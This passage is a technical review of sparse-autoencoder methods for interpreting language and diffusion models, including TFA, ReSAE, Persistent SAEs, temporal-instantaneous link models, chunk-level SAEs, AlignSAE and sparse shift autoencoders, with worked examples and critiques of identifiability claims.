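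The averages are weak evidence that the predicted code parses sentences correctly. BatchTopK's verb–object similarity was 0.77 for both kinds of sentence, well above its verb–subject similarity, so by this measure it also links the verb with the object. The predicted code for "boat" is a weighted sum over the earlier words, including "man", and both it and the predicted code for "man" draw on "The" and "old". The two codes would therefore be similar even if the method captured nothing about grammar. A code that depends little on individual words would also change little when "sailors" replaces "old".

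In a third test, all the relevant structure came from the context. The researchers placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a 3 × 3 grid and walked randomly between neighbouring positions, writing down each word they reached. Once Gemma had processed enough of the resulting 500-token sequence, its next-word predictions followed the grid, and a two-dimensional projection of its activations showed the grid's shape. The predicted code preserved this shape clearly, while the new code and the SAEs did so only partly.

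In this experiment, the researchers also replaced the final token's position in the projection with that of another word on the grid and checked whether the model then predicted that word's neighbours. Intervening on the predicted code worked for four of the nine words, while the SAEs had essentially no success. The intervention also worked on the new code for two of those four words, so the information was not confined to the predicted code. The result is modest, but this is the only one of the three tests that shows an effect on the model's behaviour.

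The predicted code also transferred to chat. The researchers applied TFA trained on the base version of Gemma to the chat version's activations on 1,000 conversations. In a two-dimensional map, the predicted code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged them smoothly from early to late. The standard SAEs and the new code separated the speakers less well.

### A map of the passage without names for its features

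The predicted code shows how a passage is organised, but its latents are not candidates for individual features. In the Gemma dictionary that Lubana and colleagues examined, roughly 2,000 latents took part in the predicted code and another 8,000 mainly in the new code, although training did not explicitly require them to specialise. The predicted codes varied in only about 20 to 30 effective directions, compared with 390 to 410 for the new codes, so many latents in the predicted code must rise and fall together.

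Without a sparsity limit, the loss cannot identify the true directions among those 2,000 latents. Suppose the context contains medicine, with direction M, and formal style, with direction F. A dictionary with the directions 2M − F and 2F − M can represent every non-negative combination of the two just as well. Medicine at strength 3 then becomes

3M = 2(2M − F) + 1(2F − M)

An ordinary SAE is penalized for using two latents where one is enough, but TFA's predicted code has no such penalty. TFA therefore drops the sparsity assumption that makes slow features identifiable in an ordinary SAE, and doesn't replace it with another condition, such as requiring the features to have different autocorrelations. TFA can isolate the space that slow features occupy, but finding the individual features in that space requires another method.

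Like ordinary SAE latents, the latents in the new code can be described with the standard tools. Examples include latents for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. The researchers judged these by inspection and did not test their causal effects systematically.

An active latent in the new code indicates that something is present beyond what the context explains, whereas in an ordinary SAE it indicates only that something is present. For example, a latent for "dog" might fire strongly at the first mention and weakly at the second, because attention can retrieve the first mention. Similarly, a topic might appear in the new code only where it begins.

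When a topic ends, a feature that continues from the context can also look partly new. Suppose the context direction contains biology and formal style at strength 2 each, and the next token keeps the style but drops biology. In (biology, style) coordinates, projecting the activation (0, 2) onto the direction (2, 2) gives (1, 1), which leaves a remainder of (−1, 1). Half of the continuing style therefore counts as new. The loss of biology appears as a negative value, which a non-negative code can represent only with a separate latent that points the opposite way. Attention could reduce this error by moving its weight to other tokens, but only if the context contains suitable ones.

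TFA's attention layer also adds parameters, which matters when Luo and colleagues compare it with their Persistent SAE.

### Residuals between denoising steps

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) apply a similar split to image-generating diffusion models in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, so one layer produces a sequence of activations for each position in the image. Time here means the denoising step, and the order of the steps is the extra signal.

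Their method, ReSAE, takes six of the 50 steps that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. For each pair of consecutive steps it fits a linear predictor by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It then keeps the first activation and replaces each later one with its residual:

r(i) = a(i) − (A(i) a(i−1) + b(i))

Here a(i) is the normalised activation at the i-th selected step, and A(i) and b(i) are the fitted weights and bias. A single BatchTopK SAE encodes the first activation and all five residuals together, with an average of 50 of its 3,840 latents active.

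Unlike TFA's attention layer, these predictors don't take the activation they predict as input, and the researchers fit them before training the SAE, so the two parts can't compete during training. A single code represents the whole sequence, so each latent describes how a feature changes over all six steps.

The residuals contain the same information as the original sequence, because adding the predictions back recovers it. But using them changes how heavily different errors are penalised. Suppose each predictor simply copies the previous value, and ignore the rescaling of the residuals. Over four steps, the errors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both give a total squared error of 4 on the raw activations. On the residuals, they become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −2, 2, −2), with total squared errors of 1 and 13. ReSAE therefore prioritises reconstructing the changes between steps over the absolute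 levels.

The same example shows why its latents should have a clearer position in time. Content that enters at the second step and stays is (0, 1, 1, 1) in the raw sequence but (0, 1, 0, 0) in the residuals, so a latent can represent it by activating at a single transition.

Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with an SAE trained on the raw sequences at the same sparsity. ReSAE explained less of the variance of the activations (0.47 against 0.58) but more of the variance of the residuals (0.31 against 0.18). In 64% of ReSAE's latents, at least three fifths of the change occurred at one transition, compared with 4% for the raw SAE. That measure uses the fitted predictors, which favors ReSAE. With simple differences between steps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%.

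The main experiment has a known correct answer, whereas the event labels for TFA's stories are only approximate. The researchers changed the prompt during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. They then summed the time profiles of the five latents whose values had changed most to estimate when the prompt had changed. The estimate was correct in 60% of 1,160 cases for ReSAE and 25% for the raw SAE, the same as guessing. When the new prompt applied from the beginning, ReSAE correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

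Separate SAEs for each step's residuals did better than ReSAE when a trained classifier could use all latents, scoring 0.63 against 0.45. Each of their latents belongs to one step, so the active latents already reveal the time. With only the five most informative latents, the two methods were about equal. The separate SAEs also can't be used to follow one feature from step to step.

ReSAE also located changes in a second type of model, a Diffusion Transformer, where the researchers switched the image category at one of three steps. Using five latents, it identified the correct step in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for a shared dictionary whose encoder also receives the step number. The two methods performed equally well when the researchers removed information about the overall size of the change.

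ReSAE avoids TFA's main drawback because it has no dense code for persistent content. Its latents stay sparse, and the linear predictors carry each latent's contribution forward, so one latent can represent something that appears early and remains throughout. However, ReSAE requires a fixed sequence of steps. This design doesn't transfer directly to language, because the third token of a text could be almost anything, while the third denoising step has a similar role in every image. Another limitation is that the prompt test measures when a latent changes, not whether its direction is correct. Yeung and colleagues also found that five latents were not enough to identify what kind of edit had occurred.

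## Features with memory, links across time and longer units of text

T-SAE and TFA divide a code into a slow part and a fast part before training. Other methods instead give each latent its own memory, link latents to one another across tokens, or encode whole passages at once.

### One memory per latent

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues begins like a BatchTopK SAE, with an encoder that turns the current activation into a sparse code a(t). Each latent then mixes its new value with the value it already had:

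hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h(t) instead of the code a(t). Every state starts each text at zero, and each latent has its own λ between 0 and 0.999. A latent with λ = 0 works like one in an ordinary SAE. The factor 1 − λ keeps states from growing without limit. For example, if a latent receives the value 2 on every token, its state approaches 2 for any λ.

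Without new input, a state halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens. This half-life is about 7 tokens at λ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

The loss does not reward persistence, so reconstruction error alone determines each λ. Suppose a topic has strength 1 throughout a passage, but its latent fires only on every other token because a limited number of latents can be active at once. Without memory, the reconstruction misses the topic half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5 per token. With λ = 0.9 and a value of 2 whenever the latent fires, the state settles into alternating between 1.05 and 0.95, and the error falls to about 0.003.

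Memory adds error after the topic ends. Latent values are never negative, so the encoder can't reset the state, which decays as λ, λ², λ³ and so on. Unless another latent cancels these leftovers, their squared errors add up to λ²/(1 − λ²), which is 0.3 at λ = 0.5, 4.3 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.99. In this example, λ = 0.9 beats having no memory if the topic lasts at least about nine tokens. But λ = 0.5 already reduces the error to 0.10 per token, so 0.9 beats 0.5 only for topics of about 40 tokens or more.

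If the latent could fire on every token, it would reconstruct the topic perfectly with λ = 0, and memory would only add error when the topic ends. A learned λ therefore reflects how much carrying a value forward helps under a given sparsity limit, and doesn't directly measure how long the feature lasts in the text.

### Mostly short memories

Most latents learn very little memory. On Pythia-160M, the median λ is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile is about 0.45, which is a half-life of less than one token. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of latents with the highest λ "slow". Their example slow latents, for subjects such as cosmology and extreme weather, have λ of 0.37 to 0.70 on Pythia and 0.77 to 0.92 on Gemma 2 2B. The longest half-life among them is eight tokens.

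Short training texts don't seem to be the cause of the low λ values. Increasing the training length from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median λ only from 0.12 to 0.15. Different starting values for λ led to nearly the same final distribution. Activations persist for longer along the decoder directions of latents with a higher λ, so ranking latents by λ is meaningful even though their half-lives are much shorter than the measured persistence. The language model's activations already contain context, and the encoder can detect a continuing topic again on later tokens.

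Separate rates are necessary to find this range. When all latents shared one λ, it settled near 0.04. With 100 shared rates, the 95th percentile of λ was 0.18, compared with 0.44 when each latent had its own rate.

Larger language models produced longer memories, with the median λ rising from 0.125 on Pythia-160M to 0.338 on Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track longer contexts. But every SAE in this comparison had 16,384 latents and a limit of about 20 active latents per token. A larger model probably has more features to fit within those limits, which would also make memory more useful.

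### Counting what the decoder reads

The encoder activates about 22 latents per token, but the decoder reads every state that has not yet faded to zero. On Gemma, it reads 560 entries on average, compared with about 20 for a BatchTopK SAE, so equal sparsity in the encoder doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. To test whether the additional entries matter, Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest entries on each token and remeasured reconstruction. The table shows the results for Gemma.

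| Method | Entries the decoder reads | Variance explained, all entries | Variance explained, 20 largest | Parameters added for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0 |
| T-SAE | 20 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Persistent SAE | 560 | 0.725 | 0.689 | 16,384 |
| TFA | 3,678 | 0.623 | 0.294 | 1.07 billion |

The Persistent SAE benefits from a few dozen of its extra entries, so Luo and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't benefit from them is slightly too strong. Limited to 20 entries on Gemma, it does better than T-SAE but worse than BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE, which scores 0.694. The Persistent SAE reaches 0.718 with 40 entries and its full score with 80, and the other 480 or so make no measurable difference. On Pythia, limiting it to 20 entries lowers its score less, from 0.933 to 0.921.

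The test may also be too harsh, because the researchers imposed the limit after training, so the decoder could not adapt to it. A BatchTopK SAE trained with 40 active latents would be a useful additional baseline. Either way, the Persistent SAE does not reconstruct better than an ordinary SAE, so any advantage must come from how it organises its latents.

TFA's score with 20 entries is not very informative, since its predicted code is dense by design. Its full score is more surprising, because Lubana and colleagues found that TFA matched BatchTopK on the same layer of Gemma, whereas here it is far behind. Lubana and colleagues trained on a billion activations. Luo and colleagues used half as many, which may not be enough for an attention layer with over a billion parameters. The Persistent SAE, by comparison, needs only one extra number per latent.

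Luo and colleagues compare an interpretability score of 0.78 for TFA's new code on Gemma with 0.89 for the Persistent SAE, but the 0.89 covers only the Persistent SAE's fast latents. Over all its latents, the Persistent SAE scored 0.85, the same as T-SAE and slightly below BatchTopK's 0.87.

### Following the subject of a text

To test what the slow latents represent, the researchers joined passages from exam questions on five subjects and trained linear probes to identify the subject at each token. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random token from a given subject above one from another subject. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares probes that use 1% of the latents with probes that use all of them.

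| Code for Gemma | How the 1% was chosen | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of latents | AUC, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | At random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, running average with λ = 0.9 | At random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, λ learned afterwards | Highest λ | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | At random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Highest λ | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

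The slowest 164 latents of the Persistent SAE contain nearly all the information about the subject that a linear probe can find in its full state. Luo and colleagues report that ranking latents by slowness works almost as well as choosing them using subject labels, and much better than starting with T-SAE's high-level block. Adding memory to an already trained BatchTopK SAE doesn't have the same effect, even with a separate λ for each latent, because the encoder has to learn its features together with their rates.

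However, a plain running average of BatchTopK codes gives the best overall result. It reconstructs individual activations badly, but it identifies the subject better than the Persistent SAE when the probe can use all latents. Unlike the running average, the Persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a few latents without making reconstruction worse.

Much of the slow latents' steadiness also comes from the averaging. Their states are very smooth, but their token values a(t) change more abruptly than those of an ordinary SAE. Slow latents fire relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, and fast latents on nouns. In one text that joined four subjects, the average similarity between the states of slow latents was 0.57 higher within subjects than between them. The difference was only 0.03 for the token values of the same latents, and 0.14 for T-SAE's high-level block.

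In a case study, Gemma processed transcripts of AI agents that had come across malicious instructions. Slow latents retained a detectable sign of those instructions up to 350 tokens later, when other codes had largely lost it. At λ = 0.92, less than 2% of a state remains after 50 tokens, so the slow latents must have fired again in the meantime, unless some have a much higher λ than the published examples.

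Each latent in this design carries only its own value forward. Luo and colleagues also tested letting an earlier latent contribute along the directions of eight other latents. Choosing latents with similar directions improved reconstruction the most. Choosing latents that often fired nearby helped only slightly more than choosing random ones with the same overlap in direction. Learning that one concept tends to follow another therefore does little to improve reconstruction.

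### Links from one concept to another

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, make such links the centre of their model. They assume that concept strengths z(t) produce the activation and also influence one another:

x(t) = A z(t)

z(t) = Σ B(τ) z(t−τ) + M z(t) + ε(t), summed over lags τ ≥ 1

The columns of A are the concepts' directions. Each matrix B(τ) contains the effects of concepts τ tokens earlier. For example, an entry of 0.5 in B(1) from "nationality" to "product" would mean that raising "nationality" by 1 on one token raises "product" by 0.5 on the next, other things being equal. M contains the effects between concepts on the same token, which must not form a loop, and ε(t) is new noise.

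Training fits a linear encoder and decoder together with the links. From the estimated strengths it calculates the part that the links leave unexplained,

ε̂(t) = ẑ(t) − M̂ ẑ(t) − Σ B̂(τ) ẑ(t−τ)

and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|ε̂ᵢ| + β (sum of the absolute values of all links)

The second term favours noise that follows a Laplace distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. The third removes unnecessary links. On real activations, the researchers also keep only the largest latent values.

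### What the identifiability theorem determines

AMUSE and SOBI require uncorrelated sources, which rules out parent and child features. The model of Song and colleagues allows sources to influence one another, so it might seem to remove that obstacle. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The noise is independent across tokens and concepts.
- At most one of its components is Gaussian.
- The process is stable, so that effects die out over time.
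- A has full column rank, and so does the matrix for the longest lag.

Under these conditions, the covariances between activations determine the noise up to order and sign, but they don't determine the concepts. For an invertible matrix S, a model with directions AS can produce the same activations if the links change to compensate. To exclude such alternatives, Song and colleagues also require each column of M to be either all zeros or have a nonzero entry in a row where every other column is zero. They argue that the version with the sparsest M then has the right directions, up to order and scale.

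This last step doesn't hold in general. Suppose "dog" influences "labrador" on the same token:

dog(t) = 0.8 dog(t−1) + ε₁(t)

labrador(t) = 0.3 labrador(t−1) + 0.5 dog(t) + ε₂(t)

This example meets all the conditions if the noise does. Now define a new variable r = labrador − 0.5 dog. Substituting it gives

r(t) = 0.3 r(t−1) + 0.15 dog(t−1) + ε₂(t)

The same-token link has disappeared, so M is now empty, which makes it sparser than the true M. The activations are the same, but the direction for "dog" has become "dog" plus half of "labrador". AMUSE produced the same mixture in the earlier example of a parent and child. Penalising delayed links as well, as Song and colleagues do in practice, doesn't help here, because the absolute values of all the links add up to 1.6 in the true version and only 1.25 in the wrong one.

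An earlier version of the paper relied on a theorem for nonlinear models. Song and colleagues replaced that theorem because it requires the sources' distributions to change in enough different ways, which can't happen in the linear model.

The requirement that A have full column rank also excludes superposition, because a matrix with more columns than rows can't have full column rank. Yet the main experiments on Pythia-160M use 3,072 latents for activations with 768 dimensions. Song and colleagues argue in the earlier version that sparse codes can make a mixture with more latents than dimensions invertible, but the theorem in the final version doesn't cover that case.

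### Recovery on synthetic data and links in Pythia

The method works well on synthetic data with as many concepts as dimensions. Song and colleagues generated sequences with known links and paired true and recovered concepts using the best one-to-one matching. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), here the average correlation between the strengths of paired concepts, stayed at about 0.9 from 128 to 1,024 dimensions. IDOL, a more general nonlinear method, ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. In a small test with three concepts, the estimated links also closely matched the true ones.

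The data in these tests are easier to handle than language because they follow the assumed equations and contain no superposition. Each sequence in the published set-up also has only two time steps. The tests show that the method can scale to the dimensions of a small language model, but they don't show that the equations describe such a model.

The researchers then trained on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, with lags of up to 20 tokens. One of the strongest delayed links, with a coefficient of 0.81, goes from a latent for adjectives of nationality, such as "Japanese", to one for nouns that often follow them, such as "brands". A link of 0.99 connects official terms such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny". The same-token links are weaker, such as the link of 0.02 from a month to a full date.

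These coefficients are the largest over the 20 lags for each pair of latents, so they don't show how far apart the words usually are. The researchers also didn't change one latent inside the model to see the effect on another. The link from "Japanese" to "brands" may simply reflect English word order, in which adjectives come before nouns.

The latents also have several meanings, so a link between two of them may not be a link between two concepts. Latent 1657, the source of the 0.99 link, stands for official terms in one list of examples and for document tags such as "UTF-8" in another. Latent 1856 appears both as an error message and as the volume number in a legal citation.

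For a more controlled test, Song and colleagues used texts with known patterns, such as legal documents in which "APPEALS" precedes "AFFIRMED". They scored each method by dividing the coefficient of the expected link by the standard deviation of all delayed links. On legal text, their method scored 19.95, while links fitted by regression to an ordinary SAE's codes scored 0.54. On emails, the scores were 2.66 and 0.74. Their method has an advantage in this comparison because its sparsity penalty shrinks most other links towards zero, which reduces the standard deviation. They mention no such penalty for the regression.

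The number of possible links grows with the square of the dictionary size. With 20 lags, 3,072 latents have 189 million possible delayed links, and 16,384 latents have 5.4 billion. When Song and colleagues trained a 16,000-latent version on Gemma, they kept only the same-token links.

### Encoding a passage instead of a token

T-SAE must still reproduce the surface details of every token, so Wang and colleagues change what the SAE has to reconstruct. A latent for the word "wait" helps reproduce those details, but a latent for someone abandoning a plan may not. The word is an unreliable sign of a changed plan, since it also appears in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance" and speakers can change plans without using it.

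Their chunk-level SAEs work with the average activation μ over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging preserves features that are active throughout the span and dilutes the rest. Suppose that in a span of 64 tokens, a topic feature has strength 1 on every token and a word feature has strength 5 on a single token. On that token, leaving the word feature out of the reconstruction adds 25 to the squared error, while leaving out the topic feature adds 1. In the average, the topic feature still has strength 1, but the word feature has strength 5/64, or about 0.08. Leaving out the topic feature therefore still adds 1, while leaving out the word feature adds only about 0.006. Surface details that recur throughout the span, such as code formatting, also survive the averaging.

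The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average that it receives. The Cross-Chunk SAE receives the average of one span, A, and has to predict that of the neighbouring span, B, and vice versa:

½ ‖μ_B − x̂(μ_A)‖² + ½ ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_B)‖²

The language model processes the two spans separately, so the activations for one contain no information copied from the other. A feature helps prediction only if it carries information about the next passage, which excludes many details that Mean-Chunk would keep. A third version, Joint-Chunk, uses all latents to reconstruct the span and the first half to predict the neighbouring span.

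Unlike the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE, Cross-Chunk's represent what the neighbouring span is likely to contain, which may differ from what made the latent fire. For example, a latent could fire on text about a wedding while its decoder direction mostly represents family life. Good prediction of the neighbouring span is therefore no evidence that a decoder direction matches the feature in the input.

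### Results for chunk-level SAEs

Wang and colleagues trained all versions on the same billion tokens, using activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active per code. A token-level SAE produces a code with this many active latents for every token, whereas a chunk-level SAE produces one for each span of about 200 tokens.

In the test that counts latents with a stable high-level meaning, Mean-Chunk scored 34.8%, BatchTopK 17.2% and T-SAE 16.8%. T-SAE's contrastive loss therefore did not increase the share of high-level latents in this comparison, although it may have moved them into the high-level block.

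Cross-Chunk was better than the token-level methods at matching passages from the same document. Given one passage, each method had to find another from the same document among 749 candidates, with little overlap in vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for T-SAE, the best token-level method. This result partly reflects Cross-Chunk's training objective, since predicting a neighbouring passage is similar to recognising one.

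In a more independent test on scientific papers, Wang and colleagues checked how often a paper's nearest neighbours, judged by their codes, came from the same field. The share was 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, 67.8% for T-SAE, 66.7% for BatchTopK and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Predicting a neighbouring chunk therefore helped modestly, but averaging alone did not. T-SAE scored marginally higher on separation between whole fields, at 0.102 against 0.100.

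The SAEs differed most in a test of reasoning. For each SAE, the researchers chose one latent that detected backtracking, in which a text abandons one approach and tries another. They then rewrote passages to remove words such as "wait" while keeping the change of approach. Mean-Chunk's latent still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, compared with less than 5% for both token-level SAEs. On the original passages, which covered several kinds of reasoning, T-SAE detected the most.

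A combined score is harder to interpret. It averages how often the latents detect reasoning without cue words and how often they correctly ignore cue words without reasoning. A latent that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning but ignore every misleading cue. The token-level latents scored below that (46.6% for BatchTopK and 25.9% for T-SAE), while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, a real but moderate advantage.

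All of these tests assess whole passages, which suits SAEs trained on passages. A single code for a 512-token span can't show where in the span a concept occurs, while token-level SAEs can show which word activated a latent.

### What each method needs in advance

All of these methods require researchers to choose a dictionary size and a limit or penalty that enforces sparsity. The methods differ in what researchers must assume about time and what is learned in training.

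| Method | Fixed before training | Learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | Size of the high-level block and distance between paired tokens | Which features enter the block |
| TFA | One dense predicted part and one sparse new part | Which earlier tokens help to predict the current one |
| Persistent SAE | Gradual forgetting at a constant rate | The rate for each latent |
| Temporal-instantaneous model | Linear links and a longest lag | Which latents are linked, and how strongly |
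| Chunk-level SAEs | Length of the spans and whether to predict a neighbour | Which features best describe or predict a span |

The Persistent SAE requires the fewest decisions about timescales, since researchers don't have to choose how many latents should be slow or how long they should last. But it makes the strong assumption that each latent fades at a constant rate. A topic usually ends at a particular point, such as a new heading, and the latent can't fade faster there than in the middle of a paragraph.

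If the span is too long, a chunk-level SAE may miss a short passage completely. A 20-token aside in a 512-token span, for example, keeps only 4% of its strength in the average. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing five span lengths during training. T-SAE can still represent the aside if the aside's features end up in the low-level block.

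## Guidance from labels, paired inputs and causal effects

Token order can help sort features by how long they last, but it can't direct a latent towards a concept chosen in advance, whereas labels can. Paired inputs require less knowledge than labels because nobody has to name what differs between them. A loss based on the network's own output requires no annotation.

### Reserved latents for labelled concepts

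*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one latent, called a slot, for each concept on a list. The other latents can learn whatever helps reconstruction. In the main experiment, the concepts are six kinds of fact about 1,000 invented people: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The researchers first trained GPT-2 to answer questions about these facts, then trained an SAE with six slots and 10,000 free latents on the activation at the last token of each question. For "Where was Alice born?", of the six slots, only the one for birth city should be active.

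Training begins with 100 passes through the data for reconstruction alone. The next 500 passes use the full loss:

mean squared error + 0.001 · sparsity + alignment + 0.01 · decorrelation + 0.5 · value

The sparsity term is the usual penalty on the free latents. If a question asks for fact r and the slots have the values s₁ to s₆, the alignment term is

−log [exp(sᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)]

This is the standard loss for training a classifier. It equals log 6 = 1.79 when all slots have the same value, and 0.09 when the correct slot has the value 4 and the others are zero.

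The decorrelation term sums the squared covariances between every slot and every free latent, which discourages free latents from duplicating a slot. The value term trains a small network to predict the answer's first token from the correct slot alone, because Yang and colleagues want each slot to support the answer as well as identify the question. But each slot holds a single number, which can hardly specify which of 341 universities someone attended. In one comparison, the value loss was still 3.4 after training, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 3% for the correct token.

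### One-hop and two-hop questions

The slots worked best in layer 6, halfway through the network. There, the most active slot was correct for every question in a familiar wording and for 91% of questions in new wordings, such as "alma mater" in place of "college". In layer 0, accuracy on new wordings was no better than chance.

To test whether the slots could control the answer, the researchers added the decoder direction of a different slot, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation. A successful swap makes GPT-2 answer a question about someone's birth date with that person's university, for example. At α = 2, 85% of swaps succeeded, compared with 54% at α = 1 and 23% at α = 10. (The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, which doesn't match these results.) In three quarters of the failures at α = 2, GPT-2 still gave the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university.

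The two-hop task requires GPT-2 to combine two relations, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model names the mentor, then the mentor's classmate. An SAE with 20 slots, one for each relation, identified the relevant relation perfectly at both steps. But swaps succeeded in at most 7.9% of cases, compared with 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the fact that attention draws on many earlier tokens, while the intervention changes only one position in one layer.

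They also tested 91 relations from a public knowledge base. The correct slot was the most active one in 98.7% of training examples but in only 75.7% of examples with new wordings or people. A longer list is therefore feasible, but the slots generalise less well.

### Leakage between slots and free latents

The researchers removed one loss term at a time and measured how often the correct slot was most active for new wordings. For swaps, they report the best strength for each version.

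| Training | Correct slot | Successful swaps | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Without alignment | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Without decorrelation | 0.69 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Without value | 0.17 | 0.72 | 100 |

Without decorrelation, the slots still identify most questions but lose nearly all control over the answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage, in which information about a concept ends up outside its slot. For example, suppose a free latent already reconstructs the part of the activation that marks a university question. The university slot can still fire on every such question and satisfy the alignment loss, but its decoder direction has nothing left to reconstruct and may shrink to zero. If it does, turning up the slot has no effect, even though the slot classifies the questions perfectly. The decorrelation term penalises this solution because the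 slot and the free latent are correlated.

The near-chance accuracy in the last row is harder to explain, because the alignment loss is still present and should be enough to train six latents to classify the questions. Some slots may have become stuck at zero, where ReLU passes back no gradient. If so, the value term may matter mainly because it keeps the slots active during training.

Decorrelation can't rule out every leak. Suppose a free latent is always 1 on university questions and equally likely to be 0 or 2 on all others. Its covariance with the slot is zero, but its value reveals the concept exactly. The penalty can also suppress correct features. A free latent for education in general should correlate with the university slot, but the loss penalizes that correlation. This is a serious drawback for language, where related concepts usually occur together.

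Leakage can also run in the other direction, when a slot contains more than its label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms using mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let Cᵢ be the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the answer to the model's task:

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

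Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

By this definition, AlignSAE's value term rewards task leakage. The loss falls if the slot's value reveals which university is correct, and the label "university" doesn't contain that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody has labelled scales, banning all unlabelled information makes its predictions worse. This is a good argument for models meant to predict accurately. But when the goal is to find out what a network represents, a concept's slot that also carries other information is misleading, even if it improves the predictions. Free latents provide another place for unlabelled information, but they don't guarantee that it will be cleanly separated from the labelled concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of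 Concept-based Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models trained jointly on concepts and a task leaked substantially even though the concepts were explicitly decorrelated.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains units in stages to limit leakage in image models. Other AI models supply labels for whether a concept is present and where it is in the image. The researchers first train the concept units to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible, then freeze them and train 36 free units on the remainder. This gives the labelled concepts priority, but the free units still read the whole activation and correct the concept units' errors, so they can contain information about the same concepts.

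El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, do without free latents and, in their main version, without an encoder. Labels determine which latents are active, and each concept has ten latents with the same learned values in every example. The reconstruction is therefore a sum of one fixed vector per concept:

x̂ = Σ uₖ, summed over the concepts k that are present

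Since each uₖ can be any vector, training amounts to linear regression on yes-or-no labels. Using ten latents per concept instead of one does not let the model represent anything more. Regression also assigns unlabelled content to the labels it appears with. If every prompt about riding a horse also mentions a plain, and "plain" is not one of the labels, the vector for riding will include the plain.

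The researchers trained this model on about 1,500 prompt embeddings from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Replacing the vector for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. Some edits also changed other parts of the image.

Labels don't have to cover every example. In an experiment with colours, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) labelled pure red as "red" only 8% of the time, and the rate fell steeply for colours further from red. Labels this sparse and noisy can still give a concept a definite place in the representation, but someone has to choose the concept.

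### Learning from differences

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, replace labels with pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways. Under the usual linear model, written here as x = Ac with concept strengths c, the difference between two activations is

x̃ − x = A(c̃ − c)

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between the activations for two texts instead of the activations themselves. Every concept with the same strength in both texts cancels out. For example, descriptions of a pink, round, matte frame and a grey, round, metallic one differ in colour and finish, so those remain in the difference while the shape and the object cancel out. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the latents can be negative because a concept can become weaker as well as stronger.

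Without a sparsity constraint, perfect reconstruction finds only the space that the changing concepts span, because any invertible mixture of the concepts fits equally well. Joshi and colleagues prove that a limit on the average number of active latents recovers the right directions, up to order and scale. The limit must equal the true average number of changes. The directions of all concepts that ever change must be linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than dimensions. For any two of these concepts, each must change without the other in some input pairs. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

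These conditions can hold for a parent feature and its child, unlike the uniqueness conditions for single activations, because a pair of inputs can differ in either feature without differing in the other. Going from a poodle to a labrador changes "labrador" but not "dog", and going from a cat to a poodle changes "dog" but not "labrador".

The theorem counts active latents, however, while the practical version limits the sum of their absolute values. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions of length one and always have strength 1 when present. Counting only these two features, the correct dictionary and one that replaces "labrador" with "dog plus labrador" have the following costs:

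| Change | Correct dictionary | Composed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cat to labrador | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Poodle to labrador | 1.00 | 2.41 |

The correct dictionary has the lower average loss only if "dog" stays constant in more than about 29% of the pairs in which "labrador" changes. The choice of pairs therefore affects which features the method finds, even though nobody labels the changes.

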